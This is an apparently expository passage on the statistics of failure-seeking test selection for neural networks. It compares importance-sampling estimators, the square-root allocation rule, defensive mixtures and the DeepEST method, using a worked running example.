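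Both numbers come from unbiased estimators of the same accuracy, applied to the same labels. The standard error is 1.54 points for the first estimator and about 12.5 for the second. Nearly every input passes, so the second estimate mostly reflects how many draws happened to fall outside the flagged region. The Hájek estimator gives an accuracy of 95.4% whether the tester calculates it directly or subtracts the 4.6% failure rate from 100%.

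The resulting estimate is slightly biased, because the average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages. In this example the bias is about 0.08 points at 200 labels, and it shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of labels, which is faster than the standard error shrinks. This bias did not trouble Hájek, who thought unbiasedness was useful only because badly biased estimates are poor whatever their other merits.

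Asgari and colleagues use the Hájek estimator with two of their 13 selection methods. They say it trades a small bias for much lower variance when inclusion probabilities are highly unequal. But they list both methods as having unbiased estimators, which is only approximately true.

The variance does not always fall. Datta and Polson (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, list three situations in which the Hájek estimator has the lower variance:

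- the measured values are all close to their average
- the sample size varies from sample to sample
- large values tend to have small inclusion probabilities

Passes in a failure-seeking test meet the first and third conditions. For failures, the opposite of the third holds, because a good risk score gives them large probabilities. In the running example, the Hájek estimator of the failure rate has a standard error of about 1.66 points, slightly worse than the 1.54 of Hansen–Hurwitz.

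Self-normalising also doesn't correct for a zero selection probability. Because the tester could never draw 3,000 of the inputs, the denominator estimates the number of remaining inputs, 7,000, and the estimator converges to their failure rate, which is 470/7,000, or 6.7%. Hansen–Hurwitz would converge to 470/10,000, or 4.7%. The true rate is 5%, so the self-normalised estimator overstates the failure rate and Hansen–Hurwitz understates it.

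## Variance: when seeking failures sharpens an estimate and when it blurs it

The weighted estimate from the 80/20 draw has a standard error of 1.54 points, the same as for a plain random sample of 200. If the tester drew 40% of the tests from the flagged region instead of 80%, the standard error would fall to 1.06 points, and at 95% it would rise to 3.01. All these estimates are unbiased, so the tester can compare the plans by their variance alone.

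### The variance with two regions

Let m be the probability that a draw comes from the flagged region. Each flagged input then has selection probability m/1,000, and each other input has (1 − m)/9,000. With Hansen–Hurwitz weights, a draw counts as 0.1/m if it is a failure in the flagged region, 0.9/(1 − m) if it is a failure elsewhere, and zero if it is not a failure.

The variance of a single draw is the average of its squared count minus the square of its average count. A draw finds a flagged failure with probability 0.4m, which contributes 0.4m × (0.1/m)² = 0.004/m to the average square. It finds a failure outside the region with probability (1 − m)/90, which contributes 0.009/(1 − m). The average count is θ = 0.05, so

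variance per draw = 0.004/m + 0.009/(1 − m) − 0.0025

The standard error for 200 draws is √(variance per draw / 200). The last column of the table gives the size of a plain random sample with the same standard error.

| Share of draws from flagged region | Expected failures | Standard error | Equivalent random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (as in random sampling) | 10 | 1.54 points | 200 |
| 40% (lowest error) | 33 | 1.06 points | 422 |
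| 60% | 49 | 1.15 points | 356 |
| 80% | 64 | 1.54 points | 200 |
| 95% | 76 | 3.01 points | 52 |

As the share of draws from the flagged region rises to 40%, the tester finds more failures and also gets a better estimate, because flagged failures make up most of the total and the extra draws measure them more precisely. But this leaves fewer draws outside the region, so each failure found there has to count for more. At 95%, a failure outside the region counts as 18, so a single one raises the estimate by 9 points.

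The minimum is where the slope, −0.004/m² + 0.009/(1 − m)², equals zero. This gives (1 − m)/m = √(0.009/0.004) = 1.5, so m is 0.4.

### Share of the tests and share of the failures

The 80/20 draw matches random sampling exactly because the flagged region contains 80% of the failures. To see why, let w be the region's share of the pool and s its share of the failures. The same derivation gives

variance per draw = θ × [ws/m + (1 − w)(1 − s)/(1 − m)] − θ²

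If m = w, the bracket is s + (1 − s) = 1. If m = s, it is w + (1 − w) = 1. In both cases the variance is θ(1 − θ), the same as for random sampling. The bracket is below 1 when m is between w and s, and above 1 when m is outside that range. Oversampling a flagged region therefore improves the estimate as long as the region's share of the tests stays below its share of the failures.

A tester knows w and chooses m, but s depends on how good the score is. The next table shows standard errors, in percentage points, for 200 labels as the share of failures that the score flags varies. The failure rate stays at 5% and the flagged region at 1,000 inputs.

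| Failures in flagged region | m = 10% | m = 40% | m = 80% | m = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 1.54 |
| 80% | 1.54 | 1.06 | 1.54 | 3.01 |
| 40% | 1.54 | 1.54 | 2.60 | 5.19 |
| 10% (useless score) | 1.54 | 1.82 | 3.17 | 6.36 |

In the last row, the failures are spread evenly over the pool, so the score is no better than chance at finding them. With 80% of the draws in the flagged region, the standard error doubles to 3.17 points, about what 47 random labels would give. The tester doesn't find extra failures either, since 5% of the inputs fail wherever the tests come from. With a 40% share, a useless score does much less harm. It raises the standard error by 0.28 points, while a score that flags 80% of the failures lowers it by 0.48.

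A small pilot sample is not enough to tell which row applies. If a random sample of 200 labeled inputs contains 10 failures, and 8 of those are flagged, the true share of failures that are flagged could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

### The square-root rule

Most risk scores give every input its own number, so the tester can set selection probabilities one input at a time. Suppose the score can be turned into a failure probability pᵢ, greater than zero, for each input. The derivation below makes four assumptions:

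- every outcome is simply right or wrong
- the probabilities are calibrated, so that a share p of the inputs with failure probability p really do fail
- the tester draws with replacement
- the estimate uses Hansen–Hurwitz weights

For any selection probabilities, the variance per draw is (1/N²) × (the sum of zᵢ/πᵢ over the pool) − θ². If inputs with the same p also have the same selection probability, calibration lets us replace zᵢ with pᵢ in the sum. To minimize the variance, the tester then chooses πᵢ that add up to 1 and make the sum of pᵢ/πᵢ as small as possible.

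The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality solves this. For any two lists of numbers, the square of the sum of xᵢyᵢ is at most the sum of xᵢ² times the sum of yᵢ², with equality when the lists are proportional. Take xᵢ = √(pᵢ/πᵢ) and yᵢ = √πᵢ. Their product is √pᵢ, and the yᵢ² add up to 1, so

(sum of √pᵢ)² ≤ sum of pᵢ/πᵢ

The two sides are equal when πᵢ is proportional to √pᵢ, so this choice is best. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the same rule for agents in simulated environments.

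In the running example, a flagged input is 36 times as likely to fail as any other, so it should be six times as likely to be tested next. With 1,000 flagged inputs and 9,000 others, the draws split in the ratio 6,000 to 9,000, so 40% go to flagged inputs, as found above.

The square root reflects diminishing returns. An input contributes pᵢ/πᵢ to the sum, so doubling its selection probability halves its contribution, and doubling it again reduces the sum by only half as much. The tester should shift probability towards risky inputs until a small increase for any input would reduce the sum by the same amount, which happens when pᵢ/πᵢ² is the same for all inputs.

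The smallest possible variance per draw is (mean of √p)² − θ², while random sampling has variance θ − θ². The difference is θ − (mean of √p)², which is the variance of √p across the pool. The possible reduction in variance therefore depends on how unequal the failure probabilities are. Even a perfectly calibrated score reduces the variance very little if it gives every input nearly the same probability.

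### Drawing in proportion to the failure probability

A more obvious plan is to make an input that is twice as likely to fail twice as likely to be selected. To compare this with the square-root rule, let πᵢ be proportional to pᵢ raised to a power a. Random sampling is a = 0, the square-root rule is a = 1/2 and proportional sampling is a = 1. Substituting these probabilities into the variance gives

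variance per draw = mean(p^a) × mean(p^(1−a)) − θ²

At a = 0 the first mean is 1 and the second is θ, and at a = 1 these values are swapped. Proportional sampling therefore has a variance of exactly θ(1 − θ), the same as random sampling, whenever the probabilities are calibrated and above zero.

The product also shows what happens at other powers. Write M(a) for mean(p^a). Cauchy–Schwarz gives M((b + c)/2)² ≤ M(b) × M(c) for any powers b and c, so the logarithm of M is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards. The logarithm of M(a) × M(1 − a) is the sum of two convex curves and so is convex too. Replacing a with 1 − a leaves the product unchanged, which puts its lowest point at a = 1/2. From there the variance rises in both directions, reaches the random-sampling level at 0 and 1, and exceeds it beyond them. (If all the probabilities are equal, the power makes no difference.)

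Any sampling steeper than proportional is therefore worse than ignoring the score. In the running example, squaring the probabilities puts 99.3% of the draws in the flagged region. The tester finds about 79 failures instead of 64, but the standard error rises from 1.54 to 8.1 points.

Proportional sampling is still attractive to someone who wants failures, because it finds more of them without making the estimate less precise. Guerriero and colleagues found that, when the score was one minus the confidence, the proportional method in *DeepSample* exposed an average of 69.8 failures in 200 tests on handwritten digits, against 14.6 for random sampling. They found no statistically significant difference between the two methods' estimates. That fits the theory, although one minus the confidence is only roughly a failure probability, and 30 repetitions may have been too few to detect a modest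 difference.

This result is consistent with the standard theorem in simulation textbooks, though the two can seem to conflict. The theorem assumes that the quantity being averaged is a fixed function of the input, known up to a constant. The best selection probability is then proportional to the quantity's size, and for positive quantities this leaves no error (Owen, *Monte Carlo*, 2018). For a tester, that would mean knowing which inputs fail, so every p would be 0 or 1 and p would equal √p. *Active Testing* (2021) confirmed this case by looking up the true losses in advance, after which a single draw gave the exact answer. A tester who has only probabilities will often draw a risky input and see it pass.

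### Active risk estimation

Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues (2010), in *Active Risk Estimation*, derived the best selection probabilities for the self-normalised estimator, which divides by the sum of the weights. Since its bias fades faster than its standard error as labels are added, they minimised the variance and ignored the bias. For right-or-wrong outcomes, their optimum makes πᵢ proportional to

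√((1 − θ)²pᵢ + θ²(1 − pᵢ)) = √((1 − 2θ)pᵢ + θ²)

The two terms on the left come from failures and passes. Because passes enter the denominator, safe inputs should get more tests than under Hansen–Hurwitz. Even an input with almost no chance of failing keeps a relative weight of about θ. When failures are rare, the formula is close to √p for all but the safest inputs. When θ is 50%, every input gets the same probability, so random sampling is optimal.

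With the self-normalised estimator, the best share for the flagged region in the running example drops from 40% to 37%, the lowest standard error rises from 1.06 points to 1.14, and the break-even share drops from 80% to 76%. Owen, citing a result by Tim Hesterberg, notes that for a rare event this estimator's ideal plan draws the event half the time and that its variance can't approach zero. With a 5% failure rate and 200 labels, the standard error can't fall below 0.67 points, even if the tester knows every failure in advance.

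The formula needs p and θ, which the tester doesn't have. Sawade and colleagues replaced p with the model's own class probabilities and θ with the average failure probability those imply. They tried this on a spam filter trained on emails received by February 2008 and tested on later ones, where its error rate was 2.45%. Over 1,000 repetitions, 70 labels chosen by their method estimated the error rate about as accurately as 200 random labels. The method was also more accurate than random sampling on two tasks of telling the digits 4 and 9 apart, with training images from one collection and test images from another.

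A second experiment gave smaller savings. Here the models had themselves learned from selected examples, and each estimate used 100 labels.

| Task | Error with selected tests | Error with random tests |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 1.37 points | 1.72 points |
| Digits, MNIST collection | 0.46 points | 0.63 points |
| Digits, USPS collection | 0.84 points | 1.23 points |

These are average absolute errors, which shrink roughly with the square root of the number of labels, so 100 selected labels gave an estimate as accurate as about 160 to 215 random ones would. This gain is close to the factor of two in the running example and well below the factor of nearly three in the spam experiment.

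Finding more failures also made the confidence intervals more reliable. A random sample with no failures has an estimated variance of zero, so its interval shrinks to a single point. The intervals from selected tests were narrower than those from random samples and contained the true value more often, though still less than the intended 95% of the time.

The method failed with naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats every feature of an input as independent and tends to give extreme probabilities. The classifier misclassified several test inputs with near certainty, so the sampling plan rarely drew them, and the estimates were worse than those from random sampling. The square-root rule is optimal only for the probabilities the tester supplies.

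### Other losses and other estimators

The same Cauchy–Schwarz argument covers outcomes other than right and wrong. If the loss on an input is ℓ, the best selection probability for a Hansen–Hurwitz estimate is proportional to √(average of ℓ²), averaged over what the tester doesn't know about that input. A loss that is always 0 or 1 equals its own square, so the rule reduces to √p. If a failure on input i costs cᵢ, the rule becomes cᵢ√pᵢ, so doubling the cost of a failure has the same effect as quadrupling its probability. Gutjahr (1995), in *Optimal test distributions for software failure cost estimation*, had already determined a minimum-variance test distribution for expected failure cost in conventional software.

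Squared error is a common loss for networks that predict a number, such as a steering angle. Suppose the errors on an input follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation σ. The squared error then averages σ² and its square averages 3σ⁴, so the best selection probability is proportional to σ², the expected loss itself. If the typical steering error is six times as large on flagged inputs as on the others, their expected loss is 36 times as high. With the regions of the running example, the best plan is then to send 80% of the draws to the flagged inputs. For right-or-wrong outcomes with the same ratio, that plan only matches the variance of ordinary random sampling.

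*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) gives the optimal sampling weight as the expected loss, without a square root. The paper uses a logarithmic loss, for which this may be a fair approximation. But a tester who applied the formula to right-or-wrong outcomes would be sampling in proportion to the expected loss, and would gain no precision over random draws.

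The best selection rule also depends on the estimator. Basu's construction starts from a guess for every input and uses the labels only to correct the guesses. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) uses an estimator of this kind and shows that the best selection probability is proportional to the typical size of the guess's error, √(average of (z − guess)²) in the notation for failures. If the guess is p itself, this is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest at p = 0.5. An input that will almost certainly fail is then as uninformative as one that will almost certainly pass, because the guess already accounts for it. This rule differs most clearly from failure-seeking when some inputs are almost certain to fail.

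The same expression appears in stratified sampling, where the tester fixes the number of tests in each region beforehand instead of leaving it to chance. Neyman allocation, a standard rule from survey statistics, makes that number proportional to the region's size times the standard deviation of its outcomes, which is √(p(1 − p)) when each test either passes or fails.

| Estimator | Best selection probability is proportional to | Best flagged share | Standard error |
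|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen–Hurwitz | √p | 40% | 1.06 points |
| Self-normalised | √((1 − 2θ)p + θ²) | 37% | 1.14 points |
| Guesses with corrections, or fixed split | √(p(1 − p)) | 34% | 1.01 points |

Fixing the split also raises the standard that oversampling has to beat. Splitting the tests in the regions' natural proportions, 20 flagged and 180 others, lowers the standard error to 1.30 points. The fixed 160/40 split stays at 1.54, so it is less precise than this baseline, and the break-even share falls from 80% to 71%.

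Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer (2010), in *Active Estimation of F-Measures*, extended the approach by deriving an optimal distribution for F-measures, which combine the share of a classifier's alarms that are correct with the share of real cases it catches. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) extends it to cases where people label only some of the selected inputs and the tester relies on a cheaper rating for the rest. If people label all of them, the paper's error formula again leads to √p for right-or-wrong outcomes. Because the input space can be large and complex, the paper suggests applying such rules to coarse groups of inputs, much like the two regions here.

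### Protection against a poor score

Underestimating every failure probability by the same factor does no harm, because the selection probabilities are scaled to add up to 1 and so stay the same. The estimate gets worse when the score exaggerates the differences between inputs.

Suppose an overconfident network reports the square of each true failure probability, for example 0.0001 for inputs of which 1% fail. A tester who samples in proportion to the reported values is unknowingly using a power of 2, and the standard error in the running example is 8.1 points. Taking the square root of the reported values brings the power back to 1 and the standard error to 1.54 points. The square-root rule therefore has some margin for overconfidence, but this network's scores use up all of it. *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021) derives a square-root optimum for general performance measures. It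 warns against treating a model's own probabilities as the truth, especially when they are very high or very low, and uses an adjusted estimate instead.

Drawing part of the sample at random from the whole pool guards against both a poor score and zero selection probabilities. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, showed that this limits the weights. If half the draws are random, every input has at least half the chance of selection it would have if all the draws were random, so no failure can have a weight above 2. Owen gives a bound on the resulting variance, which is at most 2.21 points in the running example, however bad the score.

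If half the tests come from the 80/20 draw and half from random sampling, 45% of them fall in the flagged region. With the original score, the standard error is then 1.07 points, almost the optimum, and the tester still expects 37 failures. With a useless score, the standard error is 1.90 points, compared with 3.17 for the 80/20 draw alone. A tester who already draws by the square-root rule would gain less from the mixture, and a tester with an excellent score would lose some precision.

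Li, Zrnic and Candès use data to choose how much to mix score-based and random sampling. They estimate how large the score's errors are, allow for that estimate being wrong, and pick the mixture with the lowest variance. In one of their mixing schemes, which multiplies powers of the two selection probabilities, the halfway point between proportional and random sampling is the square-root rule. They tested the method on a survey about a presidential candidate's approval, with a predictive model trained on little data. Sampling by the model's uncertainty did worse than random sampling, and the mixture did better than both. Their guarantee that the mixture is never worse than either holds for large samples and depends on estimating the errors well.

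In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a smaller language model's uncertainty to choose test questions for a larger one. When they weighted individual questions, the estimates were no better than those from random sampling on any of four benchmarks. They attribute this to questions where the smaller model was confident and the larger one was not. They then sorted the questions into five groups by uncertainty and fixed the number of tests in each, which cut the mean squared error by up to 28% with 70 labels.

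Their version of Neyman allocation is cautious. It adds 0.75 to each group's estimated standard deviation, which can't exceed 0.5, so a question in the most uncertain group is at most 1.67 times as likely to be selected as one in the least uncertain group. The square-root rule in the running example uses a ratio of six.

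## Confident mispredictions: rare draws that move the whole estimate

In the running example, the 100 failures outside the flagged region are confident mispredictions, which the risk score marks as safe. A tester who samples mostly flagged inputs rarely draws one, but each one drawn has a very large weight in the estimate.

Guerriero and colleagues (2021) give several reasons why a network can be confident and wrong. Its training data may have been biased, or it may have fitted that data too closely. Surprise scores can also miss a failure when an input closely resembles training examples but has a different correct label. Confident failures are much more common in some networks than in others. A digit classifier with 99.05% accuracy very rarely failed when its confidence was above 0.7, while a network that sorted photographs into 100 classes often failed even at high confidence.

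### Mostly a little too high, sometimes far too low

The plan that draws 95% of the tests from the flagged region has a standard error of 3.01 points. Each flagged failure lowers the accuracy estimate by about 0.05 points, and each confident misprediction lowers it by 9 points. A run of 200 draws contains, on average, 76 flagged failures but only 0.11 confident mispredictions.

| Confident mispredictions drawn | Share of runs | Typical accuracy estimate |
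|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 96% |
| One | 9.9% | 87% |
| Two or more | 0.6% | 78% or lower |

The estimates average 95% over all runs, which is the true accuracy, but few individual estimates are close to it. About nine in ten are roughly a point too high, and the rest are about 8 points or more too low.

The median error is about 1 point, the same as for a plain random sample of 200, but the RMSE is twice as large as for random sampling because squaring gives more weight to the rare large errors. The tenth of runs that contain a confident misprediction account for almost 90% of the mean squared error.

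The median can make the plan look safer than it is. Suppose another network has the same 400 flagged failures but 500 failures outside the region instead of 100, so its true accuracy is 91%. About 57% of runs would still contain no confident misprediction, and their accuracy estimates would again be near 96%. A tester who requires 93% would release this network in all of those runs. With a random sample of 200, the tester would release it only about 20% of the time.

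### Intervals that miss the true value

A tester has to estimate the standard error from the sample. In a run with 76 flagged failures and no confident misprediction, the estimated standard error is 0.36 points. The usual 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, so the tester reports an accuracy of 96.0 ± 0.7%, which excludes the true value of 95%. A run with one confident misprediction gives 87.0 ± 17.6%, which includes the true value but is too wide to be of much use.

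Across all runs, the nominal 95% interval contains the true accuracy only about 30% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other plans.

| Share of draws from flagged region | Median error | RMSE | Intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (as in random sampling) | 1.0 points | 1.54 points | 93% |
| 40% | 0.8 points | 1.06 points | 89% |
| 80% | 1.1 points | 1.54 points | 59% |
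| 95% | 1.1 points | 3.01 points | 30% |

The 80% plan has the same RMSE as random sampling, but its intervals are much less reliable. Nearly two-thirds of its runs contain no confident misprediction, and the intervals from those runs are usually too narrow. A tester who needs an interval as well as an estimate should therefore stay well below the break-even share.

Repeating the test is a weak check, because with the 95% plan two independent runs both miss the confident mispredictions 80% of the time and then agree closely. Larger samples eventually solve the problem, but a run would need 18,000 draws to contain ten confident mispredictions on average, and the pool has only 10,000 inputs. The confidence intervals in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* also have guaranteed coverage only in the limit of large samples.

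The same difficulty is well known in importance sampling, which means drawing from a deliberately altered distribution and correcting with weights. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that a small estimated variance is not evidence of an accurate estimate. For any tolerance, there is a sample size by which the estimated variance will probably have fallen below it, however hard the problem is. The sample sizes in their proof are astronomically large, but they also give a practical example, in which they simulated 100 tosses of a fair coin and used weights to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The estimated standard error stayed fairly small over a million simulations, even while the estimate was far from the known answer.

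Uneven weights don't always make the intervals unreliable. In the approval survey that Li and colleagues used, sampling by the model's uncertainty gave noisier estimates than random sampling, but the intervals still reached their 90% target coverage. Approval of a presidential candidate is much more common than a confident misprediction, so a sample was less likely to miss every answer with a large weight.

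### Spikes in two-stage sampling

One of the methods that Guerriero and colleagues tested in *DeepSample* shows the problem on real networks. Two-stage unequal probability sampling (2-UPS) first sorts the pool into ten groups of inputs with similar risk scores. For each test, it picks a group with probability proportional to the sum of the group's scores, and then picks an input at random within that group. Each failure counts as the group's share of the pool divided by the group's selection probability, which simplifies to

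weight = average score in the pool / average score in the group

Suppose the safest group contains 8,000 of 10,000 inputs and has an average score of 0.001, while the pool's average is 0.05. A failure in this group has a weight of 50, so drawing one in a sample of 200 labels lowers the accuracy estimate by 25 percentage points. A run draws 3.2 inputs from the group on average. If 1% of the group are failures, about 3% of runs will include one of them.

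Guerriero and colleagues saw this pattern in a digit classifier with 90.3% accuracy, using confidence for the risk score. 2-UPS had by far the worst RMSE of the eight methods, but its error was similar to the others' when measured using the median. They attribute the difference to a few outliers, which occurred when the method drew a failure with a misleading score. Their significance test compares ranks, so these outliers had little effect on it, and it did not single out 2-UPS.

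The outliers were larger for networks that sorted photographs into ten classes, and more frequent for less accurate networks. With the two surprise scores, 2-UPS still gave poor estimates for digits, but its RMSE was close to its median-based error. Guerriero and colleagues suggest that these scores were less likely to be misleading than confidence.

Each RMSE comes from 30 repetitions, which is too few to measure rare spikes well. In the invented example, 30 runs contain about one spike on average, but 38% of such batches contain none. A single spike raises the measured RMSE above 4 points. This probably explains why, in *DeepSample*, 2-UPS had a lower measured RMSE with 50 labels than with 800 for two of the three digit classifiers when confidence was the score. For an unbiased method of this kind, 16 times as many labels should cut the true RMSE to a quarter. But 30 runs with 50 labels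 offer far fewer chances to draw a confident misprediction, so they are more likely to contain no spikes.

Guerriero and colleagues found the simpler method, which draws each input in proportion to its own score, more stable, but the small number of repetitions may also have made it look better than it is. Suppose one failure in the safest group has a score of one in a million. With the simpler method, the chance of drawing it at least once in 30 runs of 200 tests is about 1 in 80,000. 2-UPS gives every input in the group the same chance, which for this failure is 1,000 times higher. The simpler method could therefore look stable partly because it almost never draws the most confident failures.

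### Random sampling with very rare failures

Random sampling has the same problem when failures are rare. For the digit classifier with 99.05% accuracy, a random sample of 50 labeled inputs has a 0.9905⁵⁰, or about 62%, chance of containing no failures, in line with the 18 out of 30 in the 2021 experiments. A sample with no failures gives an interval of zero width, so the nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about 38% of the time. Each failure in a sample lowers the estimate by 2 points, about twice the true failure rate.

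Hesterberg also says that standard errors can be untrustworthy in any simulation of rare events, with or without importance sampling. A comparison would therefore be unfair if it counted skewed errors against only the failure-seeking methods.

The warning is easier to notice in a random sample, though. A tester who finds no failures in 50 labels can see that the sample contains little information about failures, and can report an upper limit instead of a zero-width interval. If the failure rate were above 5.8%, a sample with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. Under the 95% plan, the tester typically finds 76 failures and may think that is plenty of evidence, even though almost all of it comes from one tenth of the pool.

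The tester can apply the same kind of limit to the unflagged inputs alone. Under the 95% plan, the tester labels about ten of them. If none of the ten fails, the failure rate outside the flagged region could still be as high as 26%, which would lower overall accuracy by 23 points. If no failures appear among the 40 unflagged inputs labelled under the 80% plan, the drop could be as large as 6.5 points. With 120 under the 40% plan, it could be 2.2 points. These limits reflect the uncertainty much better than a margin of 0.7 points, and they depend on how many unflagged inputs the tester has labelled.

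### Checking the weights

A common diagnostic is the effective sample size, calculated from the weights of all the labelled inputs, including those the network got right:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size equals n when all the weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. A typical sample from the 95% plan has 190 weights of about 0.105 and ten weights of 18, which gives an effective sample size of 12. The tester would see this warning even in a run with no confident misprediction, because the ten unflagged inputs carry the large weight whether or not they pass.

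The effective sample size is easy to misread. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) point out in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that it ignores the quantity being estimated and can never exceed n, although a good sampling plan can be worth more than n random draws. The table compares it with the number of random labels that would give the same standard error.

| Share of draws from flagged region | Effective sample size | Random labels needed, original score | Random labels needed, useless score |
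|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 40% | 145 | 422 | 143 |
| 80% | 49 | 200 | 47 |
| 95% | 12 | 52 | 12 |

In this example, the effective sample size is almost exactly the number of random draws that would match the sample's precision if the score were useless. A tester can therefore use it as a pessimistic estimate of the plan's precision, but not to choose the best plan, because it is always highest for random sampling.

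Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest another check, the largest weight divided by the sum of all the weights, averaged over repeated samples. They give 0.01 as a possible threshold. The ratio is 0.0075 for the 40% plan, 0.0225 for the 80% plan and 0.09 for the 95% plan, so only the 40% plan would pass. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) mentions the inverse of this ratio as an alternative effective sample size, which would be 11 for the 95% plan.

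Both checks can fail if they use only the weights in the sample. If the tester took 99.9% of the draws from the flagged region, 82% of runs would contain no unflagged input. In those runs, every weight would be the same and the effective sample size would be 200, the maximum. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a similar counterexample to their own check, in which a single rarely drawn point accounts for half of the total.

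Hesterberg also recommends checking that the average weight is close to 1. In the 99.9% example, it would be 0.1, because the sample covers only a tenth of the pool. His remaining check is that a few observations should not account for most of the estimated variance. This check detects when the tester has drawn a confident misprediction, but not when the tester has missed them all.

Unlike people who run simulations, testers have a finite pool and can score every input in it, so they can calculate all 10,000 possible weights before labelling anything. The largest weight is 1/(Nπᵢ) for the input with the lowest selection probability. Dividing it by n gives the most that a single draw, such as a confident misprediction, can move the estimate. Testers still can't tell from the weights how many confident mispredictions the pool contains.

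### Trimming large weights

Capping the weights is a simple way to prevent spikes. If the tester using the 95% plan replaces every weight above 4.5 with 4.5, a confident misprediction lowers the accuracy estimate by 2.25 points instead of 9. The estimate is then biased by 0.75 points, because confident mispredictions count for only a quarter of their share. But its RMSE falls from 3.01 to about 1.12 points, lower than that of random sampling.

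This improvement depends on confident mispredictions being rare, and the tester doesn't know whether they are. For the network with 91% accuracy, the trimmed estimate would average almost 95%. A tester who requires 93% would release the network about 89% of the time, compared with 57% without trimming. Trimming always raises the estimated accuracy and hides the failures that the risk score missed, so it is a poor choice for a release decision unless the tester has other evidence that such failures are rare.

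### A minimum selection probability

It is better to prevent large weights. Hesterberg's defensive mixture draws a share λ of the tests at random from the whole pool, which caps every weight at 1/λ. DeepEST, for comparison, makes about a fifth of its draws at random.

The next table adds random draws to the 95% plan while keeping the total at 200.

| Share of random draws | Expected failures | Largest weight | Standard error | Intervals containing the true value |
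|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 18 | 3.01 points | 30% |
| 10% | 70 | 6.7 | 1.85 points | 46% |
| 20% | 63 | 4.1 | 1.48 points | about 60% |
| 50% | 43 | 1.9 | 1.10 points | 84% |

If the tester makes a fifth of the draws at random, the standard error is already slightly lower than with plain random sampling, and the tester still expects to find 63 failures. The intervals improve more slowly because they are reliable only if most runs contain some confident mispredictions. Even if the tester makes half of the draws at random, about a third of runs contain none.

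Hesterberg generally used a λ between 0.1 and 0.5, with larger values for harder problems. In a simulation of a power company's oil stocks, he drew half of the cases from the original distribution and estimated the expected cost of shortages about 26 times as efficiently as simple simulation. He recommended fixing the number of random draws in advance. Each input's weight should still come from its overall selection probability, whichever part of the plan drew it. If a confident misprediction counted as 1 when the random part drew it and as 18 when the risk-based part did, the cap would not work.

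This protection makes sampling less efficient when the risk score is good. *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) notes that a mixture with a large random share behaves much like plain random sampling and loses most of the benefit of a well-chosen plan. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) analyses this trade-off for sampling distributions learned from data. In its bounds, one term grows with the errors in the learned distribution and shrinks as the random share rises, while another grows with that share. Testers should use a larger random share when they trust the risk score less.

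## DeepEST: a method built to find failures and still estimate accuracy

DeepEST (Deep neural networks Enhanced Sampler for operational Testing) uses about four-fifths of its draws to look for failures and makes the rest at random. Guerriero and colleagues designed it in 2021 to give developers both many failures to study and a trustworthy accuracy estimate from the same labels. The random draws make it work much like Hesterberg's defensive mixture with λ = 0.2.

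### How DeepEST chooses tests

The first test is a simple random draw. For each later test, DeepEST makes a risk-weighted draw with probability r = 0.8 and a simple random draw otherwise. It never labels the same input twice.

The risk-weighted draws favour inputs whose score passes a threshold. Guerriero and colleagues tried four versions.

| Version | Score | Flags an input if |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | confidence | the score is below 0.7 |
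| DSA | distance-based surprise | the score is above the mean plus two standard deviations |
| LSA | likelihood-based surprise | the score is above the mean plus the variance |
| Combined | confidence × (1 − DSA), with DSA rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | the score is below 0.7 |

The combined score represents the chance of a correct prediction. An input with a confidence of 0.9 and a rescaled DSA of 0.3 scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.63, so the combined version flags it but the confidence version does not. The combined score is never higher than the confidence, so the combined version flags every input the confidence version flags, and usually more.

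The LSA threshold is odd because variance is in squared units. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so the scale of the scores affects which inputs the version flags.

In *DeepSample*, Guerriero and colleagues give each flagged input a weight wᵢ equal to its risk score and every other input a weight of zero. If M inputs are still unlabelled and their weights add up to W, the chance that the next draw picks input i is

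qᵢ = 0.8 × wᵢ/W + 0.2/M

The published formula looks more complicated because it links each labelled input to each unlabelled one and adds up the links. With these weights, though, every labelled input adds the same amount to an unlabelled input's total, so after 50 draws the formula divides 50wᵢ by 50W, which equals wᵢ/W.

The formula doesn't use the labels, so a run of failures or passes in the flagged region doesn't change how many inputs DeepEST tests there. Guerriero and colleagues still call the method adaptive, reasoning that the inputs already selected may hint at where other failures are.

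### The estimate after each label

DeepEST calculates a new estimate of the failure rate at every step. If the tester has already found F failures and the next draw picks input i, the estimate for that step is

(F + zᵢ/qᵢ) / N

Each step counts the F failures already found and uses the new label to estimate how many remain among the unlabelled inputs. As in the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, the selection probabilities cancel, so on average zᵢ/qᵢ equals the number of failures not yet found. Adding F gives the total number of failures, and dividing by N gives θ. Each step's estimate is therefore unbiased whatever the earlier draws were, which makes the average over all n steps unbiased too. The first step contributes 0 or 1 to that average.

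Suppose the tester in the running example has labelled 100 inputs and found 33 failures, all of them flagged. Of the 9,900 inputs still unlabelled, 918 are flagged, and all flagged inputs have the same score.

| Next draw | Probability | Failure rate estimated at this step |
|---|---|---|
| A flagged failure | 32.7% | 11.5% |
| A failure outside the flagged region | 0.2% | 495% |
| A pass | 67.1% | 0.33% |

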